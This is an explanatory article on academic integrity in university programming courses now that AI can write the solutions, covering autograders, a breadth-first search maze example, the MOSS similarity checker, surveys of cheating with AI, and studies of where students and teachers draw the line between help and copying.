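# Academic Integrity in Programming Courses When AI Can Write the Solutions

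## What does a programming assignment test, and what counts as copying?

University programming courses teach students to write programs, and much of the teaching concerns algorithms. An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a class of problems, and a program is one particular text that carries it out. Courses have long graded students largely on programs they write at home, and universities have developed rules and software to ensure that the code is the student's own. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, students have been able to use generative AI models to get a working program from little more than the text of the assignment, so they can hand in correct code without having learned the algorithm behind it. Students copied code long before that, and teachers already had reason to doubt that working code meant understanding.

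### How an assignment works

A take-home assignment usually comes with a task description and starter code, a partly written program that the student completes, tests and uploads. A program called an autograder then runs the submission on a set of test inputs, compares the outputs with the correct ones and awards points for the tests passed.

Finding a way through a maze is a common programming assignment. Stanford sets it in CS106B, with the maze stored as a grid of wall and corridor squares. Middlebury College set a version in 2025 as *Homework 10*, in which students downloaded starter code and uploaded one file to the marking site Gradescope. In a simplified version of these assignments, the student must write a function that receives a grid maze, a starting square and an exit, and returns the shortest route between them. In the small maze below, dots are open squares and hash signs are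 walls. The start is the top-left corner and the exit is the bottom-right.

```
.#...
.#.#.
.....
```

This short program in the language Python solves it:

```python
from collections import deque

def shortest_route(maze, start, goal):
    queue = deque([[start]])        # routes still to extend
    visited = {start}               # squares already reached
    while queue:
        route = queue.popleft()     # take the oldest route
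        row, col = route[-1]
        if (row, col) == goal:
            return route
        for r, c in [(row, col + 1), (row + 1, col),
                     (row, col - 1), (row - 1, col)]:
            inside = 0 <= r < len(maze) and 0 <= c < len(maze[0])
            if inside and maze[r][c] == "." and (r, c) not in visited:
                visited.add((r, c))
                queue.append(route + [(r, c)])
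    return None                     # there is no way out
```

The algorithm is breadth-first search. It keeps a queue of partial routes, which at first holds one route containing only the starting square. The program takes the route at the front of the queue and looks at its last square. If that square is the exit, the search is over. If not, the program copies the route once for each open neighbouring square, adds that square to the copy, and puts the copy at the back of the queue. Because new routes always join at the back, every route of three squares comes off the queue before any route of four, so no route to the exit is shorter than the first one found.

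The program records each square it visits and ignores later routes to that square, because none can get there in fewer steps than the first. Without this record, the queue would fill with routes that double back on themselves, and the program would never stop in a maze with no way out.

In the small maze, the path splits at the middle of the bottom row. The exit is two steps away straight ahead, or six steps by a loop through the top-right corner. The program extends both routes one step at a time, so it reaches the exit by the straight one first and returns a route of seven squares. Changing `popleft` to `pop` makes the program extend the newest route instead of the oldest. This turns the queue into a stack and the method into depth-first search, which follows the loop to its end on this maze and returns a route of eleven squares. Stanford has its students make this change in the last part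 of the task, then explain in writing why breadth-first search guarantees the shortest route and depth-first search does not.

### From working code to understanding

The assignment includes that written question because the teacher wants to know whether the student understands breadth-first search, and the code alone cannot show this. An autograder checks whether one file gave the right output on some mazes. To conclude from a passing result that the student understands the algorithm, the teacher has to assume that the program also works on mazes outside the tests, that the student wrote it, and that somebody who writes a working program understands why it works.

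This reasoning fails if the tests are poor. The sample maze in Stanford's instructions has only one route from entrance to exit, so the queue and stack versions return the same answer. An autograder that used only mazes like that would give full marks to a student who had picked the wrong algorithm. High scores can also be uninformative. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel that let students use AI. The automated test scores were at the top of the scale, so they barely distinguished one student from another.

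Better tests can fix some of this, but most course rules address the separate question of whether the student wrote the program.

### The rules before 2022

The International Center for Academic Integrity's *Fundamental Values* defines academic integrity as a commitment to honesty, trust, fairness, respect, responsibility and courage. This is too general to determine whether a student may look at a friend's maze program, so courses use narrower definitions of misconduct.

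Stanford's *A System for Detecting Software Similarity* defines plagiarism in code as deliberate copying without attribution. Attribution matters because programmers routinely reuse each other's code and may do so openly. Unauthorised collaboration means working with others on a task that students are supposed to do alone. UC San Diego's *CSE 12 Programming Assignment 3*, a maze solver set in 2024, was marked "closed to collaboration". Clarke and Lancaster (2006), in *Eliminating The Successor To Plagiarism*, used the term contract cheating for handing in work that the student has paid a contractor to write. They found it by watching RentACoder, a site where people commissioned programs. Their *Assessing Contract Cheating Through Auction Sites* catalogued 910 requests from students over two and a half years, and the British ones were largely for Java assignments. The definition has since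 widened, and *What is contract cheating?*, from Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, includes work that friends or family do for free.

Harvard's introductory course, CS50, had one of the more detailed policies. *Teaching Academic Honesty in CS50* (Malan, Yu and Lloyd, 2020) prints it in full. Its central rule was that a student who needed help could show their code to others but could not look at other people's code. A student working on the maze could talk through breadth-first search with a classmate, draw the queue on a whiteboard, or show a tutor a program that loops forever. She could take a few lines from the web if she cited them and they did not solve the assigned problem. She could not search for a finished solution, split the work with a friend, pay someone to write it, or read a classmate's `shortest_route` before submitting her own.

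Students do not always draw the line in the same place. In *Same Rules, Mixed Messages*, Payne, Hackney and colleagues (2026) asked 538 students and 22 teaching assistants at Georgia Tech to classify 13 scenarios as not cheating, trivial cheating or serious cheating. In one, a student shows a struggling classmate a similar section of their own code. CS50 forbids showing a solution to someone who is stuck, yet only 8% of the students called this serious cheating and 38% said it was not cheating. In another, two people work together on homework after the professor has forbidden group work. Here 55% of students chose serious cheating, but only 7 of the 22 teaching assistants did, and students often ask teaching assistants about the rules. The survey covered one university and gave students extra credit for taking part. Because the cases were hypothetical, the answers show how people read the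 rules, not what they do.

### How similarity checkers work

To catch copying, many courses use a similarity checker, software that flags pairs of submissions whose code has the same structure. The best known is MOSS (Measure Of Software Similarity), which Alex Aiken developed in 1994. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes the method MOSS uses.

The software first removes differences that a copier can easily introduce, for example by deleting spaces and replacing every variable name with the same letter. It then cuts the remaining text into overlapping pieces of *k* characters, each starting one character after the last, and converts each piece into a number, with identical pieces always giving the same number. To save space, it slides a window of *w* numbers along the list and keeps only the smallest number in each window as one of the program's fingerprints. The choice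 depends only on the window's contents, so moving a function to another part of the file does not hide it. Two programs that share a run of at least *w* + *k* − 1 characters always share a fingerprint, and on random text the method keeps only about 2/(*w* + 1) of the numbers. With toy values of *k* = 5 and *w* = 4, it would catch any shared run of eight characters while storing two fifths of the numbers. A real checker needs a larger *k* to avoid flagging every common phrase of the programming language. Finally, the software drops any match with the starter code, which everybody is supposed to have, and ranks the pairs of programs by how many fingerprints they share.

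Renaming things therefore does little to hide copying. *As Computer Coding Classes Swell, So Does Cheating* (Bidgood and Merrill, 2017) gives an example from a Brown University professor in which somebody copies part of a maze program, changing `node.row = row` to `room.r = r` and so on. If every name is replaced with the same letter, the two lines are identical.

A match only justifies a closer look. Two honest students who follow the same instructions for breadth-first search will write some of the same lines, and Stanford's page on MOSS warns teachers not to treat the score as proof. A shared mistake is stronger evidence. At Purdue, two students in a class of about 450 handed in nearly 100 identical lines, including a mistake that made the program skip its main loop. Nobody else had made that mistake, and both students later confessed. In autumn 2019, the software used in CS50 made 6,091,800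 pairwise comparisons and produced 1,200 matches. Staff judged 116 of those worth a further look, and the course referred 38 students to the university's honor council.

A plagiarism checker can only find code that resembles other code, so it misses programs that a contractor writes from scratch and most of what a model writes.

### How common copying was

Copying was already a sizeable problem before ChatGPT. CS50 referred nearly 4% of its students a year on average from 2008. Bidgood and Merrill report that a Berkeley professor found about 100 of roughly 700 students in one class breaking the rules on collaboration or copying. They also report that as many as 20% of the students in one Stanford course in 2015 were flagged for possible cheating, a looser standard than a finding of guilt.

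The figures depend heavily on how hard the staff looked. CS50 referred nobody in 2009 and 10% of the class in 2016. Malan and colleagues suspect that they spent less time checking in 2009, and they attribute the 2016 peak partly to a more thorough weekly review. From 2014 the course promised not to refer students who confessed within 72 hours, and 89 had done so by 2019. The software had detected few of the acts they confessed to, so the true rate was probably well above 4%, though nobody knows by how much.

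### Students who could not explain their own programs

Even if a course caught every copier, its grades would still rest on the assumption that students understand the programs they write themselves. Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021) tested this assumption directly in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*. They studied an open online course in Finland that taught beginners' programming in JavaScript to working adults in autumn 2020, and 125 students agreed to take part. Right after an autograder tested their program, students typed answers to two or three short questions about it.

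In the first exercise, students wrote a short function that takes the name of a musical note and a pitch number and returns the two joined together, so "G" and 4 give "G4". The questions asked for the names of the function's two inputs, where the values of those inputs came from when the student tried the program on a web page, and how returning a value differs from printing it. Of the 72 students whose program passed every test, 27 got at least one question wrong. Nearly all could name the inputs, and most of the mistakes were on the other two questions. In the second exercise, which printed a rocket countdown using one loop inside another, 20 of the 66 students who passed could not correctly describe what both of their loops did. Across the two exercises, students made mistakes in explaining about a third of the programs that passed.

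Some of those wrong answers may have had other causes. The course was in English, which was not the first language of many students, and a clumsy sentence can look like a misunderstanding. Any answer earned the points, so students had little reason to take care. The first exercise offers some evidence that the questions measured real differences between students. Those who answered correctly earned a median of 98% of the points in the next four chapters, against 50% for those who passed the tests but answered wrongly. For the second exercise the gap was smaller, 86% against 71%, and could easily have been chance. Students with earlier programming experience also tended to answer better, so the questions may partly have been separating beginners from experienced students.

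*Automated Questions about Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Prerequisite Knowledge* (Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen, 2023) found a similar result among engineering students in a follow-up course. Of those whose programs passed, 27% failed at least one deliberately simple question about their own code. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva, 2021) cites earlier research on university students who could produce a working program but were unsure of their own code.

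These studies cannot show how the students arrived at their programs. Some may have copied, and others may have made random changes until the tests passed. Either way, a working program earned them credit for understanding they did not have.

### Two kinds of harm

Payne and colleagues give two reasons for universities to care about integrity, which are that students should learn what the course sets out to teach and that a qualification should be believable. Copying can damage either one without the other. A student who already knows breadth-first search but buys a maze program because she is short of time gets a dishonest grade and is unfair to classmates who did the work, but she loses little learning. A student who copies the answer to an ungraded practice maze gains no unfair marks, but he has not worked out why the oldest route must leave the queue first. Some of the Finnish students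 may well have broken no rule, but their points still overstated their understanding.

The learning is harder to protect than the grade. Most CS50 students spent more than 12 hours a week on their problem sets, and the staff chose not to rely more on supervised exams partly because they hoped students learned most from the problem sets. When the staff caught a copied program, they could correct the grade, but the student had still missed the practice.

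## How much coursework can AI do, and how many students hand in its work?

Before 2022, a student who wanted to avoid writing a program usually had to get it from another person. AI models can now write almost anything an undergraduate programming course assigns, and nearly all students use them for something. It is much less certain how many hand in AI-written code against the rules, partly because many courses allow some use of AI.

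### From suggested lines to whole projects

Some of the first tests used GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that suggests code from a comment or a few lines of starter code. It ran on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. At Gonzaga University, the student Ben Puryear and his adviser Gina Sprint gave Copilot introductory assignments in computer science and data science. Human graders gave its solutions between 68% and 95%, and the code was mostly unique, according to the university's *AI could pass a Comp Sci course on its own* (2022). *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (Delphino, 2025) lists eight studies from 2022 to 2024 in which AI tools solved many assignments correctly, and two from 2023 in which they passed entire courses.

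These results are now mainly of historical interest. The tools of that period were good at short exercises and poor at anything that spread over many files. A Georgia Tech student whom Delphino interviewed said that ChatGPT could not take on a full project and had to be fed the work "in chunks". Working this way takes some understanding of the program, because the student has to decide what the pieces are and how they fit together.

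Much of that work can be done by a coding agent, a model that can read a project's files and write, run and correct code without step-by-step instructions. For the maze assignment, a student could give the agent the folder of starter code and ask it to finish the task. The agent would read the instructions, write `shortest_route`, run it on the sample mazes, and fix whatever failed. The student would not have to know that the program uses a queue. A model can also explain why breadth-first search finds the shortest route, so a correct answer to that question on a take-home assignment is no longer strong evidence that the student understands the algorithm.

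In August 2026, after spending five months looking into AI in teaching, a committee of MIT staff and students reported that AI can give credible answers to almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate curriculum, including coding assignments (MIT, 2026). This is the committee's judgement. It did not publish marks for AI-written answers, and a credible answer may still lose points.

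According to the committee, teachers of MIT's advanced software engineering class often had to set small and somewhat unrealistic projects because students could not build more in one semester. The committee now considers it reasonable to expect students with AI coding tools to build software of nearly production quality in that time. Its sample course policies still mention ambitious software projects that current tools cannot complete, but introductory courses do not set projects of that size.

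### What a copier no longer needs

A student who wanted to copy a maze program in 2015 needed a source. A classmate had to agree to share and could get into trouble too. A contractor charged a fee and needed time, and teachers could come across the request online. Solutions on the web were free, but a similarity checker would match students who had copied the same one.

AI removes most of these obstacles. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of students at Middlebury College, describes tools that can do problem sets instantly and at almost no extra cost. The student needs no accomplice, so nobody else has to know. The risk of matching a classmate also falls, because a model writes new code on each request. Two students who paste in the same short assignment may still get programs with the same structure, and a teacher then has to work out whether they copied each other, used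 the same model or each found the obvious answer.

Delphino points out a further difference. In an ordinary plagiarism case, the teacher can lay two programs side by side and show that one came from the other. AI-written code has no published original to compare with, so even a teacher with a well-founded suspicion has less to show a disciplinary panel. (Some software tries to recognise AI-written code from the code alone, with its own problems.)

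Contractors sold students finished programs, but AI can also give smaller amounts of help, such as explaining an error message, repairing one line or suggesting a test. Many teachers welcome some of this. The number of students who use AI is therefore a poor guide to how many copy, and the figures need to be sorted by what they measure.

### Nearly everyone uses AI for something

Whether a use of AI is misconduct depends on the rules of the course. *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (2026) describes a Python course with 217 students at a large American university in autumn 2025. The syllabus let students use tools like ChatGPT if they listed them and said what the tools had helped with. A student there could ask ChatGPT for a function as long as they disclosed it, but in a course that banned AI this would break the rules even with disclosure.

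The best-known figures on use come from a yearly survey of full-time undergraduates by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) reported that 88% had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) put the figure at 94%. The surveys covered 1,041 students in December 2024 and 1,054 in December 2025, with answers weighted to represent British undergraduates and a margin of error of about three points.

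The 94% covers any student who has ever used AI in at least one of the listed ways while preparing assessed work. The most common was asking for an explanation of a concept, at 61%, and about half had used AI to summarise an article. A quarter had generated text and then edited it before putting it into their work. Only 12% had included AI-generated text directly. This last group has grown quickly, from 3% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, and it is the nearest the survey comes to a measure of copying. (Freeman's summary gives 18% for direct inclusion in 2025, but his main text shows that this figure is for AI text that students had edited.)

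Even the 12% is not a rate of misconduct. Stephenson and Armstrong note that universities encourage or require many students to use AI in assessments, and 15% of the students surveyed considered it acceptable to include AI text directly. The 12% may also miss some copying, because a student who copies an AI's solution to a maths problem might not think of it as text. The survey covers students in every subject. In a separate question about AI use for any purpose that academic year, 17% said they had used it to write computer code. The share must be far higher among programming students, but the published results do not separate them out.

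Surveys at MIT give a better idea of use among technical students. In autumn 2025 the student newspaper, *The Tech*, surveyed 659 undergraduates as part of a larger poll. Of these, 46% used language models every day, and another 30% several times a week. Around 70% used them for help with coding, and over half for completing coursework, which could mean either permitted help or cheating. Participation was voluntary. The MIT committee's own survey in spring 2026 had a response rate of only 12%, and heavy users or worried students may have been more likely to reply. Apart from the surveys, the committee saw fewer students coming to office hours and taking part in online discussions.

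Some students do not disclose their AI use. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026), a review of research on AI and assessment, cites a survey of 94 law students in which 71% said they did not indicate in their work when they had used AI. Not disclosing breaks a rule only where a course requires disclosure. Delphino's interviewee had not disclosed using ChatGPT either, and explained that the course had no policy on it.

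### Asking students whether they cheated

The largest attempt to measure cheating with AI appeared in *Science* in May 2026. Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley and colleagues in Australia and at Cornell used a survey of more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 American research universities. The students answered in the 2023–24 academic year, mostly in spring 2024, so the data were two years old on publication. About two thirds had used generative AI, and almost 40% used it at least once a month. Both figures are lower than those in British surveys from late 2024 onwards.

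People tend to hide behaviour that could get them punished, even in an anonymous survey. The researchers therefore used list randomisation, in which students see a list and say only *how many* of the items apply to them. This lets students reveal cheating without any individual admitting to it.

Suppose the list has four harmless statements, such as "I have a part-time job" and "I have changed my major". A computer randomly picks half of the students to see only these four. The other half also see a fifth, "I have handed in AI-written work when I knew it might not be allowed". Students report only how many statements are true for them, so a student who answers "two" doesn't reveal which two. If the first group reports 1.80 items on average and the second reports 1.89, the extra 0.09 must come from the fifth statement, apart from chance, because random assignment makes the groups otherwise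 alike. This means that about 9% of students count the fifth statement as true.

The protection is incomplete because anyone who answers "five" has admitted to everything, so a good list contains harmless items that are unlikely to all apply to the same person. The list method is also much less precise than a direct question, because the harmless items add random variation to the answers. If individual counts typically vary by about one item (a standard deviation of 1), a survey of 1,000 students would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, too wide to measure something as rare as 9%. Asking the same students directly would give a margin of about two points, though their answers might be less honest. With 95,000 students, the list method's margin falls to a little over one point, but estimates for smaller groups, such as the students of one subject, are less certain.

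The study's headline estimate was that at least 9% of the students who used AI had cheated with it, according to a UC Berkeley article by Maya Kapoor. Only about two thirds of the students surveyed used AI, so this is roughly 6% of everyone in the survey.

The rate rose with frequency of use, from 7% among monthly users to 26% among daily users. Chirikov told Kapoor that he does not know whether frequent use leads to cheating or whether students who are inclined to cheat use AI more often. Daily use has become much more common since 2024, but today's daily users may not behave like the early adopters, so updating the estimate by applying the 26% rate to them could give the wrong result.

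Chirikov separately regards the 9% as conservative because list randomisation makes it easier for students to admit cheating they know about, but misses students who broke a rule without realising it. Rules on AI vary from course to course, and the Middlebury study found that many students there thought their courses' rules were unclear.

The wording of the question also causes problems. In Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students' GenAI misuse* (2026), Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell of Arizona State University point out that the question asked about submitting AI-generated content as one's own work, knowing that this may not be allowed. That covers a program or an essay, but not using AI to answer a multiple-choice quiz, which is how many large biology courses test students. Only 5% of biology students counted as cheating on this measure, and Chan and Brownell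 argue that the difference from fields such as computer science may partly reflect what students hand in. If they are right, the question suits programming courses fairly well, since a copied program is the kind of content it describes, but comparisons between subjects are unreliable.

Chan and Brownell also call the results historical data. During and shortly after the survey, AI tools became able to handle images and audio, and then to reason through harder problems. Chirikov himself says the survey feels like it came "from a past life". Its estimate is best read as an early minimum, from years when AI could do less.

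Direct questions have sometimes produced higher numbers. Delphino sent an anonymous survey to a class of about 120 students in Georgia Tech's online master's programme in computer science. It asked how many times they had used AI to generate code for a programming assignment when the professor did not allow it, a wording meant to make an admission easier than a plain yes or no. Of the 49 students who gave usable replies, 40 had ever generated code with AI, and 35% of those 40 admitted doing so against the rules. That is 28% of all 49, and it would be around 12% of the whole class if none of the other students had done it. The class is too small and specialised to tell us much about undergraduates.

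None of these surveys can show that AI has caused a wave of cheating, because students cheated at high rates before AI tools were available. Delphino cites a 2003 study in which almost 80% of about 500 computing undergraduates admitted cheating at some point. He also cites another study from that year that put plagiarism in computer science at 20% to 30%, about the same as his own 28%. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reviews two studies of middle and high school students and reports that the cheating they admitted to was already high before ChatGPT and has stayed level since. Students who do not regard AI help as cheating would not report it. Still, if total cheating has barely changed, some students may have switched from copying each other to copying from a model.

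### Looking at the code they handed in

This switch should leave traces in the submissions. *The Clash of Codes* (Zuzarte-Reis, Tajdini and Verano Merino, 2026) looked for them by comparing 1,614 submissions from first-year students in 2022 and 2024. The students took an introductory Python course at a Dutch university, with the same teacher and the same three take-home assignments in both years. The 2022 students did the assignments in September, two months before ChatGPT came out.

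The researchers first ran each year's programs through JPlag, a similarity checker, and recorded each student's closest match with any classmate. A score of 1 means JPlag found no difference in structure. They then asked ChatGPT and Gemini to solve the same assignments and measured how closely each 2024 submission resembled the nearer of the two AI solutions.

| Assignment | Exact match with a classmate, 2022 | Exact match with a classmate, 2024 | Median similarity to an AI solution, 2024 (0 to 1) | Code with syntax errors, 2022 | Code with syntax errors, 2024 |
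|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: arithmetic | 48.2% | 52.0% | 0.64 | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 2: functions, lists, reading files | 61.4% | 1.3% | 0.19 | 15.7% | 10.8% |
| 3: classes and objects | 0% | 1.5% | 0.51 | 8.4% | 6.5% |

On the second assignment, most students in 2022 handed in a program that exactly matched a classmate's, and in 2024 almost none did. The paper's summary describes this as a 60% decrease, but the share of exact matches fell by 60 percentage points, which is a relative decrease of about 98%.

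The authors suggest that students moved from sharing code with each other to using AI, which gives each of them a slightly different program. That is plausible, and it fits one result from the third assignment. The typical closest match between classmates rose from 0.42 to 0.69 without many exact matches, as might happen if students drew on the same few models. But the authors note that they have no direct measure of AI use and cannot show what caused the changes.

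The data give some reasons to doubt that AI explains the fall in copying. The assignment on which copying collapsed is also the one where the 2024 programs looked least like the AI solutions. Their median similarity was 0.19, which is surprisingly low if students simply pasted in what ChatGPT gave them. Perhaps a single solution circulated among students in 2022 and none did in 2024, which would produce the same fall without any AI. AI may still have written many of the 2024 programs, and they may have looked different because students used other prompts, other versions of the models or their own edits. The AI solutions in the study date from March 2025, and each is only one of many the model could have written.

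High similarity to an AI solution is also weak evidence that a student used AI. In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, nearly half of the students on the arithmetic assignment submitted a program that exactly matched a classmate's. There are few sensible ways to write a short program that adds and multiplies, so a student working alone will often write what a model writes. About a tenth of the 2024 submissions for that assignment were identical in structure to an AI solution, and some of those students may not have used ChatGPT.

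Comparing the 2022 programs with the AI solutions too would have been a useful check. The authors left them out because they predate ChatGPT, but that would make them a good control. If the 2022 programs had also scored about 0.5 on the third assignment, the resemblance in 2024 would not be evidence of AI use. For the third assignment, inconsistent file names in 2022 also kept the authors from spotting students who took the course twice, and they warn that this may have inflated the similarity scores.

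The syntax errors are perhaps the best evidence against wholesale copying from AI. A syntax error is a mistake in the form of the code, such as a missing bracket, that stops Python from running the program. Current models seldom make such mistakes in short programs, so widespread pasting should have made them rare. In 2024, more than a tenth of submissions for the second assignment still had one, and the declines since 2022 were small enough to be due to chance. Students can break AI code by pasting it together badly, but at least some of these students probably wrote their own.

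### Use in a course that provided the AI

When a course supplies the AI, researchers can see what students ask for instead of inferring it from the finished code. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 248 students in three successive groups through the same beginners' Python course at a Japanese university. Every student had access to a GPT-based assistant through a web page that recorded the conversations, and the instructors asked students to cite any outside sources. Ordinary use of the assistant was therefore allowed.

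At the start of the course, 36.8% of the 2023 group said they actively used generative AI. This rose to 63.9% in 2024 and 91.7% in 2025. Students also asked the assistant for help more often, averaging about three requests a week in 2023 and nearly five in 2024 and 2025.

Students also changed what they asked for. The researchers sorted a sample of the messages by purpose. Requests to write or complete code made up 43% of the sample in 2023, 8% in 2024 and 17% in 2025. In 2024, about half of the messages asked the assistant to check code the student already had. By 2025, the most common request, at 36%, was for help understanding an error message. So a smaller share of messages were requests for code in the group with the highest use than in the 2023 group.

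This is encouraging if the records show everything the students did, but they probably do not, because they cover only the course's own assistant. A student who wanted a complete solution could get it from ChatGPT, and had some reason to, since the researchers were recording use of the course's assistant. Part of the change may also be due to differences between the groups, since the group sizes were only 62, 126 and 60, and the share of messages asking for code fell and then rose again.

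The students' marks hardly changed. The 39 students who took the course in early 2023, before AI use was common there, averaged 96.5 on the weekly assignments. The next three groups averaged 96.3, 98.2 and 98.4, differences that could easily be due to chance, and final grades were also similar. Ma and colleagues suggest that the marking explains some of this, because students could resubmit an exercise until it passed every test. Under that system, almost everyone ends up near full marks whether they write the program themselves, get help from a teaching assistant or ask a model to write it.

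## Where does getting help end and copying begin?

Students in the Japanese course could ask the assistant to explain an error message or to write the whole function. Their marks were about the same either way, but the work they had to do themselves was very different.

In *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models*, Ibitoye and Popoola (2026) surveyed 225 computing students, who reported using models most often to explain concepts, learn new material, find information, debug and generate ideas. Some of these uses leave the exercise to the student, while others do most of it for them. The difference is easier to see on a particular assignment.

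### Five requests about one maze

For the maze assignment, the student has to choose a method that fits the problem, decide how to store routes and visited squares, write all this in Python, find her own mistakes, and explain why the route is the shortest.

| The student asks for | What the model does | What the student still does |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of what a queue is | Explains one idea from the course | Works out that the maze needs a queue, then designs, writes and repairs the program |
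| The reason her own program fails | Finds the mistake | Has already chosen the method and written the code; makes the correction |
| A plan | Chooses breadth-first search and sets out the steps | Turns the steps into Python and finds her mistakes |
| Code, which she then rewrites | Designs and writes the program | Reads the code and tries to reproduce it |
| A finished program, which she submits | Everything, including the written explanation | Uploads the file |

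Help tends to grow from the top of the table to the bottom, but the details can change the order. Suppose a student has typed `pop` where she needed `popleft`, and her program returns eleven squares instead of seven. To find out why, she would have to follow the queue by hand for a few steps, which may teach her more about queues than writing the program did. A model can point to the wrong word at once, so she can skip that work. A plan gives more help than its lack of code suggests, because it is the algorithm and leaves only the Python to write. When students rewrite a model's code, one who rebuilds the function from memory has to recall how the search works, unlike one who only changes the variable names line by line.

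Hak, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Observing Without Doing*, borrow a distinction from earlier research on how students seek help. In instrumental help-seeking, a learner asks for a hint or partial information to continue working alone. In executive help-seeking, the learner asks for the complete answer to save effort. Asking an AI what a queue is would normally be instrumental, while pasting the assignment into it would normally be executive. A request for a plan could be either, depending on what the student does next.

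### Four possible dividing lines

A disciplinary panel has to start with whether the course allowed the help, because students can't break a rule the course doesn't have. But permission is a poor guide to how much of the work a student did. In a course that bans AI, a student who asks a model what a queue is breaks the rule, even if they then do the whole exercise themselves. In a course with no restrictions, a student can paste in the assignment and submit the result without breaking a rule or thinking about the problem.

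Disclosure doesn't settle where help ends and copying begins either. A student who writes "ChatGPT wrote this program" at the top of the file has been honest, but the program is no evidence of what she can do. Failing to disclose, meanwhile, may be a minor lapse. Payne and colleagues asked instructors, teaching assistants and students about a student who uses an algorithm from a website that the syllabus allows, without citing it. Four of the six instructors and half of the 22 teaching assistants said this was not cheating. Students were stricter, and 72% called it cheating, though most of those thought it trivial.

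Many teachers care most about whether the student can explain the code. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (Rahe and Maalej, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which almost every educator considered it unethical to submit generated code without understanding it. Only 60% still considered it unethical if the student had first read and understood the code. But reading a solution is easier than finding one. A student might study a model's maze program for twenty minutes, explain correctly why the oldest route leaves the queue first, and still be unable to come up with the method for a new problem. The test can also wrongly suggest copying, since some of the Finnish students who could not explain their programs had probably written them without any help.

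The last possible test is whether the student did the part that the exercise is meant to teach. This comes closest to the reason for setting homework, and it explains why the same request for help can be harmless one week and defeat the purpose of the exercise in another. For example, code that reads a maze from a file is incidental in a unit on search but is the whole lesson in a unit on files. However, students have to know which part matters, and that is hard for beginners to judge. The test also doesn't settle questions of fairness. If a course bans AI and a student writes the search herself but has a model write the code that displays the maze, she has done the important part but still cheated, and she has saved the hour that her classmates spent on the display.

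None of the four criteria is enough alone, but each can be used for something different. A teacher can use the purpose of the exercise to decide what to allow, then tell students the rule. That rule is the fair standard for judging a student, and disclosure helps the teacher see whether the student followed it. A student's explanation is evidence about her understanding, which matters whether or not she broke a rule.

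### How students and teachers judge the same cases

Without a stated rule, people disagree widely. The autumn 2024 Georgia Tech survey included two scenarios about ChatGPT and one about helping a classmate, which is a good comparison. The table shows the share of students, and the number of teaching assistants and instructors, who chose the mildest and the harshest of the three labels. The rest chose the middle label, "trivial cheating".

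| Scenario in the survey by Payne and colleagues | Students (538): not cheating | Students: serious | Teaching assistants (22): not cheating | Teaching assistants: serious | Instructors (6): not cheating | Instructors: serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a classmate's code to help find an error | 76.0% | 1.5% | 19 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Giving ChatGPT one's own code and asking for help with an error | 33.6% | 19.0% | 13 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
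| Asking ChatGPT about a concept, then using a little of its sample code to repair one's own | 43.7% | 8.0% | 13 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Students were more than twice as likely to find debugging help acceptable when it came from a classmate as when it came from ChatGPT, although the help itself is much the same. The comparison is not exact, because students imagined giving help in the first scenario and read about somebody receiving it in the second. They may also have been thinking of their own courses' rules, since the scenarios didn't specify a policy.

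The gap between teaching assistants' and instructors' views could cause practical trouble. A student who asks a teaching assistant whether she may show ChatGPT her code will probably hear that this is fine or nearly so, but the instructor who later reads the case may think it serious. Only three of the six instructors chose "serious" in each ChatGPT scenario, though, and six is far too few to represent the profession.

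*Relying on LLMs* (2026), a smaller interview-style study, suggests that the disagreement is mostly about certain uses. It compared the practices of 16 computer science students with the views of 6 instructors. The two groups disagreed about having a model solve programming quizzes and partly about having it implement projects, but broadly agreed that it could correct a student's quiz answers. The study also found that instructors were moving away from bans and towards counting records of AI use in the grade.

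### The same rules in Canada and South Korea

Written rules do not remove the differences either. In autumn 2024, Harrington, Zlotnikova and colleagues (*Did Alice Do Wrong?*, 2025) gave 262 students at the University of Toronto Scarborough and 48 at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea eight short stories in which a beginner called Alice uses AI on a programming assignment. Students rated how far they agreed that she had acted unethically and that she had broken their institution's rules, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Both universities let instructors set the AI rules, and the surveyed courses had identical policies.

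The Canadian students averaged 2.6 on ethics and 2.81 on the rules, and the Korean students averaged 1.78 and 1.80. All four averages were on the lenient side of neutral, partly because Alice submits little or no AI-written code in five of the eight stories. The groups agreed most about the ethics of a story in which she pastes the assignment into the model, reads its code, closes the window and writes her own. They disagreed most when she puts the model's code into her submission.

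Harrington and colleagues attribute the gap to culture, arguing that Canadian students prize individual originality while Korean students are more likely to see knowledge as shared. This may be right, but the evidence is weak. The Canadians were taking an introductory course for students from other subjects, while the Koreans were mostly third- and fourth-year students in data science courses, though the researchers found no effect of year of study. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently, as the researchers acknowledge. Culture could also have explained the opposite result. They describe South Korea as a culture that dislikes uncertainty, and cite a 20-country survey in which people from such cultures were *more* likely to regard AI use as misconduct.

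The study is more informative about what students in both countries react to. The researchers classified the stories by how much AI code Alice submitted, how much understanding she showed and when she turned to the tool. All three affected the judgements, but the amount of code had by far the largest effect. Some of that gap may be due to how the stories were classified. In one story, Alice asks for a working version of a function she cannot fix and pastes it in, and the researchers counted this as high understanding. If students saw no understanding there, the study would underestimate how much understanding matters to them.

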